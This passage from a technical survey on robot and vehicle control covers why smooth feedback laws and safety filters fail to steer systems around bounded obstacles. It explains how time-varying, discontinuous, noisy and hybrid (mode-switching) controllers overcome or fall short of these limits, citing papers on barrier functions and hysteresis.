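A trajectory can also fail without coming to rest. In the plane, Mestres and colleagues rule out limit cycles, which are isolated closed orbits, by choosing α(h) = ah with a large enough slope a. Every bounded trajectory then converges to a rest point.

This remedy can fail in three dimensions. Their example is a system that approaches the origin without control. Its first coordinate decays at rate 1, and the other two spiral inward at rate 6. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The filtered system has a limit cycle on the surface of the ball, a circle of radius about 0.92 in the plane x₁ = 2.4. Because the cycle lies on the edge of the safe set, it exists for every choice of h and α.

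Let φ be the angle on the ball measured from its far pole, (3, 0, 0). The sliding motion then satisfies dφ/dt = sin φ (2 − 5 cos φ). Trajectories on the pole's side of the cycle slide to the pole, which is a trap, while those on the other side slide away from the pole and around the ball. Few trajectories therefore follow the cycle, but on the ball's surface it is the boundary of the region where trajectories slide into the trap.

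Some trajectories go to infinity, and sometimes the safe set forces this regardless of the filter. Consider a cart with position x and velocity v, controlled through its acceleration u, and suppose the safe set requires v ≥ x − 1. The cart can rest at the goal x = 0. But if it starts at x = 2, it must move right at speed 1 or more, and this minimum speed increases as it moves. Every controller that respects the constraint therefore sends it to infinity. Mestres and colleagues show that for every linear system with fewer controls than state variables, there is a half-space safe set that forces some trajectories to infinity. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is when the obstacle is a pillar, then for any bounded set of starting points, a steep enough linear α keeps the trajectories bounded.

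### Why one smooth certificate fails

Conflicts between V and h cause these problems, so one approach is to merge the two into a single function, called a control Lyapunov–barrier function W. This function is smooth, lowest at the goal, and high on the unsafe set. At every safe state except the goal, some action makes W decrease. A controller that always lowers W would be safe and reach the goal.

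Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed control Lyapunov–barrier functions in 2016 for avoiding a bounded set of unsafe states. *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”* (Braun and Kellett, 2020) showed that no such function can exist for a bounded unsafe set, and that the examples in the original paper don't satisfy its own assumptions.

We can see why by picturing W as a landscape. The pillar is a peak, the ground rises again far away, and the goal is the lowest point. If a loop of string around the peak slides downhill, it can't slip over the peak, so it comes to rest across a mountain pass behind the pillar. The ground at the top of a pass is level, so ∇W = 0 there. Since dW/dt = ∇W·(f + gu), no action can make W decrease there, whatever the system's dynamics. A navigation function has the same pass, but its definition allows one.

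In *Unsafe Point Avoidance in Linear State Feedback*, Braun, Kellett and Zaccarian reach the same limit by considering the controller. Sontag's formula turns a smooth control Lyapunov function into a continuous feedback law, but no such law can steer the system around a bounded obstacle from every starting point. Methods that combine Lyapunov and barrier functions in this way therefore work only when the constraint describes an unbounded set, such as everything behind a wall.

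Using separate Lyapunov and barrier functions doesn't avoid the problem. The two are strictly compatible if some action always satisfies both conditions with room to spare. In *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) show that a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when a single continuously differentiable Lyapunov function certifies both safety and stability. No such function exists for a bounded obstacle, so every pair must conflict somewhere. In the running example with V = ‖x‖²/2, the conflict is at (4, 0), where lowering V requires u₁ < 0 and safety requires u₁ ≥ 0.

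A merged certificate can still work if it doesn't have to cover every safe start. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves that a smooth Lyapunov function exists on the set of starts from which the system both stays safe and converges. For the filtered robot, this set is the whole floor except the ray behind the pillar.

If the shape of the safe set allows it, one function may cover the whole set. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) gives conditions that a designer can verify for a given V and h, even when actions are limited, and then patches the two into one smooth function. For bounded obstacles, Braun and Kellett propose Lyapunov functions that are not smooth. Such a function can have a crease where a smooth one would have a saddle point. The function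 decreases on both sides of the crease, but a controller that follows it has to change its action abruptly there.

### Smooth laws that reach the goal from almost everywhere

*A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) presents a smooth design that has no traps if a condition on curvature holds. The design works without a map, using only the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, which a laser scanner can measure.

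Let k be the nominal velocity and η the unit vector that points away from the nearest obstacle. The law chooses the velocity u that minimises

½‖u − k‖² + ½ψ (u·η)²

The first term penalizes departures from the nominal velocity, and the second penalizes motion toward or away from the obstacle. The weight ψ is zero when the obstacle is far away or the robot is already moving away from it fast enough. It grows without limit as a robot that is heading for the obstacle reaches the safety margin. Setting the derivative to zero gives

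u = k − φ (k·η) η, with φ = ψ/(1 + ψ)

The law removes a fraction φ of the velocity component along η. At the margin, φ = 1, so a robot heading inward can only slide along the edge. The law can be as smooth as the designer likes if the nominal controller and the distance to the obstacles are smooth enough, whereas the usual barrier filter has a kink where it starts to intervene. This smoothness makes the law easier to use on robots with mass, whose controllers may need derivatives of the velocity command. The law keeps the robot safe with any sufficiently smooth nominal controller and never commands a higher speed than that controller.

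Convergence also requires the nominal controller to move the system downhill on a function V that is lowest at the goal. At each undesired equilibrium, the obstacle's edge must curve more sharply than the level surface of V in at least one direction along that edge. Smaili and Berkane prove that, under these conditions, every undesired equilibrium is unstable and trajectories from almost every starting point converge to the goal. The exceptions are the starting points whose trajectories end at an undesired equilibrium, which form a set of zero volume.

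In the running example, with the safety margin included in the pillar's radius, the law excludes the same ray as the barrier filter. Like that filter, it changes only the velocity component toward or away from the pillar, so the sliding equation is again dθ/dt = 3 sin θ and the extra smoothness does not shorten the delay near the ray.

With the nominal controller u = (−x₁, −6x₂), the curvature condition fails and the trap at (4, 0) remains. The condition also fails at the bottom of a dent in a planar obstacle. It is easier to satisfy in three dimensions because one suitable direction is enough, and even some saddle-shaped surfaces satisfy it. When the condition fails, Smaili and Berkane suggest flattening the level surfaces of V near the trap, which in the example means lowering the factor 6 to less than 4. A robot without a map would first have to detect that it was getting stuck, and they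 leave a detection method to future work.

Smaili and Berkane's simulations in two and three dimensions include several obstacles, but the control law responds only to the nearest one. A designer could add up penalties for all nearby obstacles, but they warn that this can create new traps, and their proof of convergence would no longer apply.

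## Does it help to let the control jump or change with time?

The theorems so far concern control laws whose action depends only on the current state, and continuously. Coron, Praly and Teel (1995) describe two main strategies for systems that no such law can stabilize: letting the action also change with time, or letting it jump. Time dependence removes the obstruction caused by missing directions of motion, but not the one caused by a pillar. Jumps remove both, as long as the controller measures the state exactly.

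### A law with a clock

A time-varying law u = k(t, x) can give different actions in the same state at different times. Coron proved in *Global asymptotic stabilization for controllable systems without drift* (1992) that every controllable system without drift has a smooth law of this kind that makes the goal globally asymptotically stable. According to Jongeneel and Moulay, Samson had already found one for the nonholonomic integrator, and Pomet described a more explicit method in *Explicit design of time-varying stabilizing control laws* (1992).

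Recall that the integrator is a robot at (x, y) with a counter z, where dx/dt = u, dy/dt = v and dz/dt = yu − xv. Let w = (z + xy)/2, which changes at the rate yu, and let p = y − w sin t. A law on Pomet's pattern is

u = −x − y(w − p sin t), v = w cos t − p

Then V = (x² + w² + p²)/2 satisfies dV/dt = −u² − p², so V decreases until u and p are zero. If they stayed zero, x and w would be constant and y would equal w sin t. The formula for u would then give x + w² sin t = 0 at all times, which is possible only if x and w are both zero. So the robot converges to the goal from every start. On the way it sways along y with an amplitude proportional to w, and its small movements along x turn the swaying into loops that reduce the count.

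Brockett's proof doesn't apply because it needs a fixed region with the velocity arrows pointing into it everywhere on its edge. Here the region where V ≤ c moves with time. At every instant the arrows fail to point inward at some places on the edge, but the robot stays inside because the edge moves too. We can also treat the clock as an extra state that runs round a circle. The target is then the goal at all clock times. This set is a circle, which has Euler characteristic 0, so the theorem on stabilizing sets doesn't rule out stabilizing it.

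The drawback is slow convergence. Near the goal, averaging over one sway gives dw/dt ≈ −w³/4, so reducing w from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 20,000 time units, or about 3,000 sways. M'Closkey and Murray's *Exponential stabilization of driftless nonlinear control systems via time-varying, homogeneous feedback* modifies Pomet's method to get exponential convergence. For the integrator, this means making the sway's amplitude proportional to the square root of the count, so that each sway removes a fixed fraction of the count, but the law is then no longer smooth at the goal.

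Letting the control depend on time also helps when the permitted actions form separate intervals, as in the disk example of Mestres and Cortés. Sontag discusses a one-dimensional version with the goal at 0. There, a continuous law must cross the gap between the intervals somewhere between x = 1 and x = 2, and the system moves away from the goal in the band of states where it crosses. A time-varying law can move this band slowly toward the goal and then quickly back. A state to the right of the band follows it inward. When the band moves back, it passes the state so fast that the state hardly moves. The state is then between the band and the goal, and can continue to the goal without crossing the band.

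### The pillar is still there

If the robots in the loop around the pillar all start at the same moment under a time-varying law, neighbouring robots get nearly the same command at every instant, so the loop stays unbroken. The rest of the argument then works as before if the goal is uniformly stable, meaning that a robot that enters the small disk D′ never leaves the larger disk D, and the same D′ works for every entry time. Stability is always uniform for a law that is periodic in time. Jongeneel and Moulay present a theorem by Bernuau, Perruquetti and Moulay that rules out uniform stabilization of rotating bodies for the same reason.

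Without uniformity, a clock can bring every robot to the goal, though not in a way anyone would want. With the goal at distance 3 from the pillar's centre and at angle 0, take dr/dt = 3 − r and, near the goal,

dθ/dt = −θ + 3 max(0, θ − e⁻ᵗ)

with counter-clockwise motion everywhere else. A robot that is past the goal by an angle of at most e⁻ᵗ turns back, and one that is farther past it goes round the pillar and arrives from the other side. Every robot arrives, and the goal is stable for each starting time. But the margin keeps shrinking. If distances are in metres, then after ten time units a push of 0.14 millimetres is enough to send the robot on another lap.

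Letting the control change with time doesn't help the pendulum on a moving pivot either. Polekhin shows that adding a torque at the pivot also doesn't help if the torque is too weak to lift the pendulum from the horizontal.

### Continuous memory

A controller may also have a memory m that changes continuously, as the hidden state of a recurrent neural network does. The action is then k(x, m), and m follows its own continuous rule. Two robots at the same place can act differently if their histories differ.

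If every robot on the loop starts with the same memory, the combined states (x, m) form an unbroken loop at all later times, and so do the positions alone. If every robot reached the goal and the goal were stable, the loop of positions would end up in a small disk around the goal without crossing the pillar, which is impossible no matter how the memories change. The argument also works if the network updates its memory in discrete steps, since each update is a continuous function of the old memory and the new observation.

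Belabbas and Ko (2024) prove this for general state spaces in *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization*. They consider a strong requirement, that the system and its memory both settle at particular values, and a weak one, that only the system does. Neither can be met from every starting state unless the system's own state space is contractible. They also allow designs in which the memory is attached to the state with a twist. For example, if the system moves on a circle and its memory is a number between −1 and 1, the combined states could form a Möbius strip instead of an ordinary band.

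A twist can still reduce the number of failures. With ordinary memory, the loop argument applies separately to each initial memory value, so each value has its own failing start. With a twist, a single combined state may be the only one that fails. For example, one can attach an angle to a telescope's pointing direction so that the combined states form a three-dimensional sphere, which becomes contractible when a single point is removed.

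### What is a solution where the control jumps?

Passing the pillar on the nearer side is a simple discontinuous law for a robot, but it isn't obvious what the closed loop does at a jump. Sontag gives the example of a point on a line that moves left at speed 1 when x ≥ 0 and right at speed 1 when x < 0. The equation has no solution starting from x = 0, because the point would have to move left, but as soon as it did, its velocity would be to the right.

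Filippov's remedy allows, at each point, any average of the velocities found arbitrarily close to it. The point at x = 0 may then have any velocity between −1 and 1, so it can stay where it is. But this brings back the old problem at the pillar. Suppose the robot moves with velocity (1, 1) just above the dividing line and (1, −1) just below it. On the line, (1, 0) is one of the averages, so one Filippov solution runs straight toward the pillar. At the pillar's edge, the average of sliding up and sliding down is zero, so the robot stops.

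In 1994 Ryan proved that Brockett's condition remains necessary for discontinuous control laws under Filippov's definition of a solution. Coron and Rosier showed that if a discontinuous law stabilizes the goal of a control-affine system in Filippov's sense, then so does some law that is continuous everywhere except possibly at the goal. In these systems, the average of several velocities is the velocity produced by the averaged action, so averaging the actions smooths out the jump.

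Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization*, avoided averaging by treating the controller as a computer would run it. The controller measures the state, calculates the action, and holds that action constant until the next measurement, so the motion is well defined even if the law has jumps. A law stabilizes the goal in this sense if, for any two distances r < R, sufficiently frequent measurements ensure that every trajectory starting within R of the goal comes within r of it and then stays there. The overshoot must also be small when R is small.

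They proved that a system has such a law exactly when it is asymptotically controllable. This means that for each start some schedule of actions brings the system to the goal, with only small detours if the start is close and without actions that grow beyond all bounds near the goal. The proof has three steps, which Sontag outlines:

1. Define V(x) as the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from x, for a suitable cost. V is continuous but may have creases. For the robot, V could be the length of the shortest safe path, which has a crease behind the pillar where the paths on the two sides are equally long.
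2. Smooth V slightly by replacing V(x) with the minimum over y of V(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2α²), where α is small.
3. At each measurement, choose the action that lowers the smoothed function fastest. Away from the goal, each holding period then lowers it by at least a fixed multiple of the period's length.

The original theorem covers systems in ordinary space. In *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds*, Malisoff, Krichman and Sontag (2004) extended it to all smooth state spaces, including the set of orientations of a rigid body. They place the state space inside a larger ordinary space, extend the system so that states outside the original space can be steered back to it, and apply the theorem there. The floor around a pillar is also a smooth state space, so with exact measurements a jumping law removes the global obstruction as well as the local one. The law has to jump because,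 under a continuous law, the robot's position at the next measurement depends continuously on its current position, and the loop still doesn't break.

### Measurement errors near the dividing line

A small measurement error changes the action only slightly if the law is continuous, but near a jump it can reverse the action. Suppose the robot can misjudge its position by up to 1 millimetre and moves away from the dividing line at 0.5 metres per second, toward whichever side it believes it is on. If it measures every millisecond, it moves 0.5 millimetres sideways between measurements. From 0.25 millimetres above the line, it may read a position below the line and move down to 0.25 millimetres below, where it may read a position above the line and move back up. An unlucky sequence of errors can keep this going until the robot reaches the pillar.

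Measuring less often helps. If the robot holds each action for more than 4 milliseconds, it moves more than 2 millimetres, so the next reading is certain to be on the side it moved to. Sontag gives a general theorem of this kind, in which the tolerable error is proportional to the shortest time between measurements. The measurements must be frequent enough for the control law to work, but not so frequent that errors can cancel each move. This controller is no longer pure state feedback, because it holds each action for a short time regardless of the state.

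If the measurements may be arbitrarily frequent, a law that tolerates small errors exists exactly when the system has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function, as Sontag also reports. For control-affine systems, the same condition guarantees a law that is continuous away from the goal. So in these systems jumps gain nothing that survives both errors and fast sampling. In other systems they can. Sontag's example is

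dx₁/dt = u₂u₃, dx₂/dt = u₁u₃, dx₃/dt = u₁u₂

This system can't produce a velocity whose first entry is zero and whose other two are nonzero, so it fails Brockett's condition. But at every state other than the goal, some action reduces x₁² + x₂² + x₃², so a discontinuous control law can stabilize the system despite small errors.

Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues (2006), in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, proved that no state feedback, continuous or not, can guarantee that a robot gets past an obstacle from every start when its measurements contain errors, however small. Let A be the set of starts from which the robot can pass above the obstacle, B the set from which it can pass below, and L the line where the two sets meet. For every ε > 0, if the robot starts within ε of L, some piecewise-constant measurement error no larger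 than ε keeps it within ε of L for as long as it remains in a chosen bounded region. That region may be the one it has to leave to avoid a crash.

The proof idea is that while the error e is constant, the measured position x + e moves exactly as a robot with no measurement error would move from there, and the robot's true position x moves parallel to it.

1. Suppose the true position is in A, within ε of L. Choose an error shorter than ε that puts the measured position in B.
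2. The measured position now follows a path that passes below the obstacle, so it stays in B.
3. The straight segment from the true position to the measured one runs from A to B and must cross L. The segment is shorter than ε, so the true robot is within ε of L.
4. If the true robot crosses into B, choose a new error that puts the measured position in A, and continue in the same way.

The theorem also covers a robot arm that may deliver an object to either of two places. Near the line halfway between them, small errors can keep the arm from reaching either one. The 2006 paper also constructs a switching controller that tolerates these errors, and the next section explains how such controllers work.

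### Does a failing set of zero volume matter?

Jongeneel and Moulay argue that the failures of a good continuous controller are negligible only in an idealized setting. There, a robot placed at random in the round room never starts exactly on the failing segment behind the pillar, but even arbitrarily small disturbances give the set of bad starts a positive volume.

The 2006 theorem shows how large the set becomes. In that room, the segment is 4 metres long. If measurement errors can reach 5 centimetres, the starts at risk fill a strip 10 centimetres wide, which covers 0.4 of the room's 75 square metres, or about half a percent of the floor. Sanfelice and colleagues simulated a vehicle that moves downhill on a smooth function with a saddle near the obstacle. Without errors, it reached the target from two starts near the axis through the obstacle and the target. With errors chosen to stabilize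 the saddle, it ended up at the saddle after starting 0.1 units off that axis.

An ordinary sensor is unlikely to produce these worst-case errors by chance, but some common faults have the same effect. If a sensor rounds the sideways coordinate to the nearest 10 centimetres, every robot in the strip appears to be exactly on the line, and a symmetric continuous law sends it straight to the rest point behind the pillar. Friction can have a similar effect, because the commanded speed is small near a rest point, and a motor that doesn't respond to weak commands stops there.

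Even when nothing disturbs the robot, it will miss any given deadline if it starts close enough to the failing line. Robots also don't usually start at random places. If a charging station and a workbench stand on opposite sides of a pillar, the robot may start on the failing line every day.

The objection is therefore sound for a robot that has well-spread starting points, errors independent of its position, and no deadline. It is much weaker if arriving late is dangerous or someone can tamper with the sensors.

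### Random noise

If errors can hold a robot at a saddle, deliberate random noise might free it. Close to the saddle of the filtered robot, a small sideways displacement y grows at rate 3. With random kicks of strength σ, it follows

dy = 3y dt + σ dW

where W is Brownian motion, the limit of many small independent steps. If the robot starts exactly on the line, y is normally distributed after time t, with mean 0 and variance σ²(e⁶ᵗ − 1)/6. For σ = 0.001, the probability that the robot is within 0.1 of the line is 46% at time 2, 2.4% at time 3 and 0.12% at time 4. The robot leaves the saddle with probability one, and usually soon. But the probability that it is still there never reaches zero, so there is no fixed time by which it is certain to have left.

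Noise can't do better, because the loop argument still applies. Suppose all the robots on the loop get the same random kicks, and the kicks never push a robot into the pillar. Neighbouring robots still move almost alike, so the loop stays unbroken and still surrounds the pillar. Whatever the kicks are, at every moment at least one robot has not yet reached the goal, though the noise makes it unpredictable which one.

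A controller can also choose at random between two continuous laws that agree near the goal but fail on different lines. It tosses a coin, follows the chosen law for a fixed period, and tosses again. If the period is long enough, then wherever the robot is, at least one of the laws brings it close to the goal within that period. The probability that the robot has not yet come close to the goal therefore at least halves with each toss, and after ten tosses it is below one in a thousand. The controller must follow each chosen law for a while, because if it tossed the coin at every instant, the robot would move with the average of the two velocities, which is also a continuous law with a rest point of its own.

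## How does a controller with a discrete memory get around an obstacle?

A controller that tosses a coin and then follows one law for a while has to store the result of the toss, and with that memory it can work without the coin. A single bit q, which stands for "pass left" or "pass right", lets the point robot reach its goal from every safe start, even with small measurement errors. The robot keeps to its chosen side until the other side is clearly better. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C uses it too. Because the thresholds differ in the two directions, a small error can't cause rapid switching.

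### Flowing and jumping

With a discrete memory, the closed loop becomes a hybrid system, which moves continuously at some times and jumps at others. Poveda and Teel (2025), in *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems*, define such a system with state z by four items:

- The flow set C contains the states in which the system may move continuously.
- The flow map f gives its velocity there, dz/dt = f(z).
- The jump set D contains the states in which the system may jump.
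- The jump map g gives the state after a jump, z⁺ = g(z).

The robot's state z consists of its position x and the bit q. During flow, the robot moves with the velocity its current mode prescribes, and q stays constant. At a jump, q changes and the position stays the same. Where the flow set and the jump set overlap, the system may flow or jump, so one starting state can have several trajectories.

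In the round room, the pillar is at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 0), and the robot comes from the left. In the mode "pass above", the designer rules out a wedge of floor that widens from the pillar down to the wall. The remaining floor has no hole, so a continuous control law can steer the robot to the goal from anywhere on it. The mode "pass below" rules out a wedge above the pillar. If the robot is in the wedge that its current mode rules out, it switches to the other mode.

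### When to switch

Sanfelice and colleagues turn this idea into a general rule. Each mode q has its own feedback law and Lyapunov function V_q, which decreases under that law and grows without limit toward the edge of the mode's region. The designer chooses a factor μ > 1 and a smaller number λ, with μ − λ > 1. The controller may stay in mode q as long as V_q is at most μ times the lowest value among all the modes' functions. It may switch to another mode p as soon as V_q ≥ (μ − λ)V_p.

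The current mode's Lyapunov function decreases between switches, and at each switch the new mode's function is lower than the old one's by a factor of at least μ − λ. The controller therefore can't keep cycling between modes.

Their first example is a robot arm that may deliver an object to either of two targets, (−1, 0) or (1, 0). Mode 1 heads for the left target and mode 2 for the right one, each V is proportional to the squared distance from its target, μ = 2 and λ = 0.7. On the line through the targets,

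V₁/V₂ = ((1 + x)/(1 − x))²

This ratio reaches μ − λ = 1.3 at x = 0.066 and μ = 2 at x = 0.172. Mode 2 has the mirror-image thresholds.

| Position x | In mode 1 (heading left) | In mode 2 (heading right) |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.172 | Continue | Must switch |
| −0.172 to −0.066 | Continue | May switch |
| −0.066 to 0.066 | Continue | Continue |
| 0.066 to 0.172 | May switch | Continue |
| Above 0.172 | Must switch | Continue |

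Sanfelice and colleagues derive two limits on the measurement error. The first is about 0.1, the width of the strip where mode 1 may either continue or switch. With a larger error, the measured position can skip across the strip, and the model may have no valid next step. The second is about 0.12, the distance between the points where the two modes may first switch. An arm that has just switched to mode 2 at one of these points switches back only if an error moves its measured position to the other.

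This second limit is too high for the worst errors because it assumes that the arm is at a threshold. Suppose instead that the arm is at 0 and switches as soon as it is allowed to. An error that alternates between slightly more than 0.066 and slightly less than −0.066 then makes it switch back and forth indefinitely. If the targets are two metres apart, the arm can therefore reliably tolerate errors of up to about 6.6 centimetres. The gap between the thresholds is narrowest on this line, and the tolerance is twice as large one metre above it.

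In their second example, a vehicle has to pass a small round obstacle at (1, 0) to reach a target at (3, 0). It starts at (0, 0.2) in the mode that passes below the obstacle. Errors of size 0.08 push it upward into the jump set, where it switches modes, then passes above the obstacle to reach the target. The error tolerance is zero at the obstacle and grows with distance from it.

### Where the loop breaks

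The loop argument fails because neighbouring robots can end up in different modes. Suppose robots start all around the pillar in the mode "pass above". Only the robots in the wedge below the pillar switch modes immediately. Two robots a millimetre apart at the edge of the wedge can therefore have different values of q and may pass the pillar on different sides. The loop breaks there, and its pieces can gather at the goal. A continuous memory can't separate neighbours in this way.

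A memoryless, discontinuous control law also breaks the loop, but always on the same line, and small errors can hold a robot there. With hysteresis, the line where the robot switches depends on its mode. After the robot switches, an error can undo the choice only if it is large enough to carry the robot to the line for switching back, which is some distance away.

Trajectories no longer depend continuously on the start in the usual sense. Two robots may make the same switch at slightly different times, and between those times their memories differ completely. Poveda and Teel therefore compare the graphs of two trajectories, which are close if the same jumps occur at nearly the same times. With this measure, small errors again have small effects, provided the system satisfies mild regularity conditions. Sanfelice and colleagues prove a related result for their own controller. For any bounded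 set of starts that keeps clear of the obstacle, and any chosen distance from the target, the robot comes within that distance and stays there if the errors are small enough.

Hybrid control also removes the local obstruction of the wheeled robot. Sanfelice and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Prieur, Goebel and Teel. If some schedule of bounded actions can steer a system to its goal from each starting state, then the system has a hybrid controller that tolerates small measurement errors. The construction patches together many local control laws and is not very explicit, so Sanfelice and colleagues looked for a simpler one.

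### Many obstacles in any dimension

*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas) extends the method to many obstacles in two or more dimensions. The controller has three modes. In mode 0 the robot heads straight for the goal, and in modes 1 and −1 it slides around an obstacle.

Heading straight for the goal brings the robot closer to the centre of a round obstacle wherever the robot is outside the ball whose diameter runs from the goal to that centre. Within a thin shell around the obstacle, the region where this happens is shaped like a helmet. The robot starts to slide when it enters a thin helmet and returns to mode 0 only when it leaves a slightly larger one. The gap between the two helmets provides the hysteresis.

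Sliding around a ball is motion on a sphere, where no single continuous law can succeed from every start, so Berkane and colleagues use two sliding modes. Each mode steers toward its own point between the obstacle and the goal, and has an unwanted rest point on the opposite side of the obstacle. The designer removes a cone around that rest point from the mode's flow set. The two cones don't overlap on the helmet, so at least one mode is always available, and two modes are enough in any number of dimensions.

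The proof of convergence requires each detour to bring the robot closer to the goal by at least a fixed amount before the next one begins, which bounds the number of switches. Large, flat obstacles can violate this requirement, because a long detour around one may lead the robot away from the goal and straight into the neighbourhood of another. The robot would stay safe but might never arrive. Berkane and colleagues exclude such layouts with a spacing condition, which balls satisfy whenever they don't overlap. Their simulations use nine obstacles in the plane and five in three-dimensional space. Thirteen of these fourteen obstacles are too flat or too close to the goal to meet a standard condition that guarantees a navigation function.

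The controller in *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (Sawant, Polushin and Tayebi, 2024) needs neither the map nor the spacing condition, because it stores more than a mode. When an obstacle blocks the way, the robot remembers the point where it met the obstacle and chooses a plane through that point, the goal and the interior of the obstacle. It then follows the obstacle's surface within this plane, which prevents it from wandering over the surface or retracing its path. It leaves the surface only when the straight path ahead is clear and it is closer to the goal than the remembered point is, by a fixed margin.

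### Potential functions that take over from each other

Even without an obstacle, a potential function for a rotating body has unwanted critical points, where a controller that follows it downhill exerts no torque. Mayhew and Teel's *Hybrid Control of Rigid-Body Attitude with Synergistic Potential Functions* uses several potential functions and switches to the one with the lowest value when the current one exceeds it by a fixed amount δ.

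A wheel on a fixed axle illustrates the method. Let θ be its angle from the target, and let q be 1 or −1:

V_q(θ) = 1 − cos(θ + 0.3q(1 − cos θ))

Both functions are zero only at the target. The first peaks at about 148°, where it equals 2 and the second equals about 1.45. The second peaks at 212°. With δ = 0.4, the controller always switches away from a function before the wheel reaches that function's peak. Between about 159° and 201°, the controller keeps whichever function it is already using, so a wheel that starts half a turn from the target turns counter-clockwise if q = 1 and clockwise if q = −1.

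Mayhew and Teel call a family of functions synergistic if, at every unwanted critical point of each function, some other function in the family is lower by more than a fixed positive amount. The smallest such difference is the synergy gap. They prove that their controller brings a rigid body to rest at the target attitude from every attitude and spin exactly when this gap exceeds δ. In the proof, friction-like torques reduce the total energy between switches, and each switch reduces it by an amount proportional to δ.

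In a synergistic family, wherever one function has an unwanted critical point, another function must be lower. Every smooth function on the set of orientations has at least four critical points, so at least three are unwanted. Engineers commonly use a type of function that has exactly four. A designer can choose several functions of this type whose only shared critical point is the target, but Mayhew and Teel showed that no finite family of them is synergistic. A family of two suffices if the designer warps one standard function in two opposite ways, much as in the wheel example. In Mayhew and Teel's simulation, the gap is about 0.6 and δ is 0.5. When the body starts near a critical point of the standard function, a smooth controller exerts almost no torque for a long time, while the hybrid controller turns the body immediately.

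*Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) applies the idea to a nonholonomic vehicle that has to get around one obstacle. It also allows for controls whose direction of effect is unknown.

### Barrier functions with a memory

*Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (Matias and Silvestre, 2025) combines hysteresis with the barrier functions that safety filters use. The method encloses the obstacle in a convex polytope, and the controller enforces only one side at a time, as if that side were an endless wall. With a wall, unlike a bounded obstacle, the Lyapunov and barrier functions can be chosen so that some control input satisfies both of their conditions at every point on the safe side.

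Suppose a square with sides at x = ±1 and y = ±1 encloses the pillar, and the robot starts at (−3, 0). The robot first stays to the left of x = −1 and heads for a temporary target on that line, above the square. Once it is far enough above y = 1, it switches to staying above that line and moves right. Finally, it switches to staying to the right of x = 1, where the goal lies. It uses each line as a boundary at most once, so it can't circle the pillar.

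Matias and Silvestre also tested a controller that plans 20 steps ahead by optimisation. It avoided getting stuck too, but each plan took about 0.2 seconds on average, twice the interval between its commands. The hybrid controller instead computes its commands from an explicit formula.

Aircraft and ships can't stop in front of an obstacle, so they have to steer around it. An ordinary barrier function fails when such a vehicle heads straight for the obstacle's centre, because a slight turn to either side has almost no effect on the rate of approach. *Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Multi-Agent Systems* (Haraldsen, Matouš and Pettersen, 2025) uses two barrier functions, one that evaluates the heading as if it were rotated left by a fixed angle and one that evaluates it as if it were rotated right. Steering loses its effect on each function at a different heading, so the controller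 switches to the other function before the vehicle reaches that heading. The hysteresis width has to stay below the synergy gap, which is proportional to the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

Haraldsen and colleagues guarantee that a vehicle stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. They also give a condition under which a limited turning rate is sufficient. The condition is very conservative, since the vehicles in their simulations kept their distance even though the limits on speed, turning and acceleration didn't satisfy it.

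*A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (Wang, Akhtar and Sanfelice, 2025) describes a controller that switches a car with limited steering between a planner, which brings the car near a given path, and a local controller, which keeps it on the path. A barrier function keeps the speed away from zero, where the local controller has no solution. Brockett's condition doesn't rule out this design because the car never has to come to rest.

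The designs differ mainly in the obstacles they can handle and in what the controller has to know:

| Work | System | Obstacles | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfelice and colleagues | Point in the plane | One, enclosed in a box | Location of the box |
| Berkane and colleagues | Point in two or more dimensions | Fixed, separate ellipsoids, with extra spacing unless they are balls | Centre and shape of each |
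| Sawant and colleagues | Ball in two or more dimensions | Fixed and convex, with gaps wide enough for the robot, in a convex room | No map, only a range sensor |
| Matias and Silvestre | Systems that can move in every direction | One bounded obstacle of any shape | A convex polytope that contains it and not the goal |
| Haraldsen and colleagues | Vehicles that can't stop | Moving disks with limited speed and acceleration | Their positions and motion |
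| Wang and colleagues | Car with limited steering | Any that leave a given path clear | The path |

In the first three designs, the controller sets the velocity directly. *Explicit Construction of Stabilizing Robust Avoidance Controllers for Linear Systems With Drift* covers linear systems that can move even when the controller applies no input. Its controller keeps the system out of small spheres around isolated points.

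*Geometric Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and Sanfelice, 2026) develops a general theory of hybrid systems on curved state spaces, such as the set of attitudes or a Möbius band. Each mode adds a separate copy of the state space, and no path connects the copies, so there is no natural distance between two states in different modes. The paper therefore defines stability using neighbourhoods instead of distances, and proves a Lyapunov theorem on that basis. Designers can use the theorem to check the stability of a hybrid attitude controller without placing the state space inside a larger flat one.

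### What the memory costs

A hybrid controller takes more work to verify. The designer has to show that the flow and jump sets together cover every safe state, that every jump leads to a usable mode, that no flow set contains an unwanted rest point, and that the controller can't switch infinitely often in a finite time. Berkane and colleagues have to choose seven numbers for each obstacle, within bounds that depend on one another. In one simulation by Haraldsen and colleagues, five vehicles and two obstacles form 20 pairs with one bit each, giving more than a million combinations of modes. Their theorem covers one pair at a time, and they check only by simulation that the vehicles can satisfy all the constraints together.

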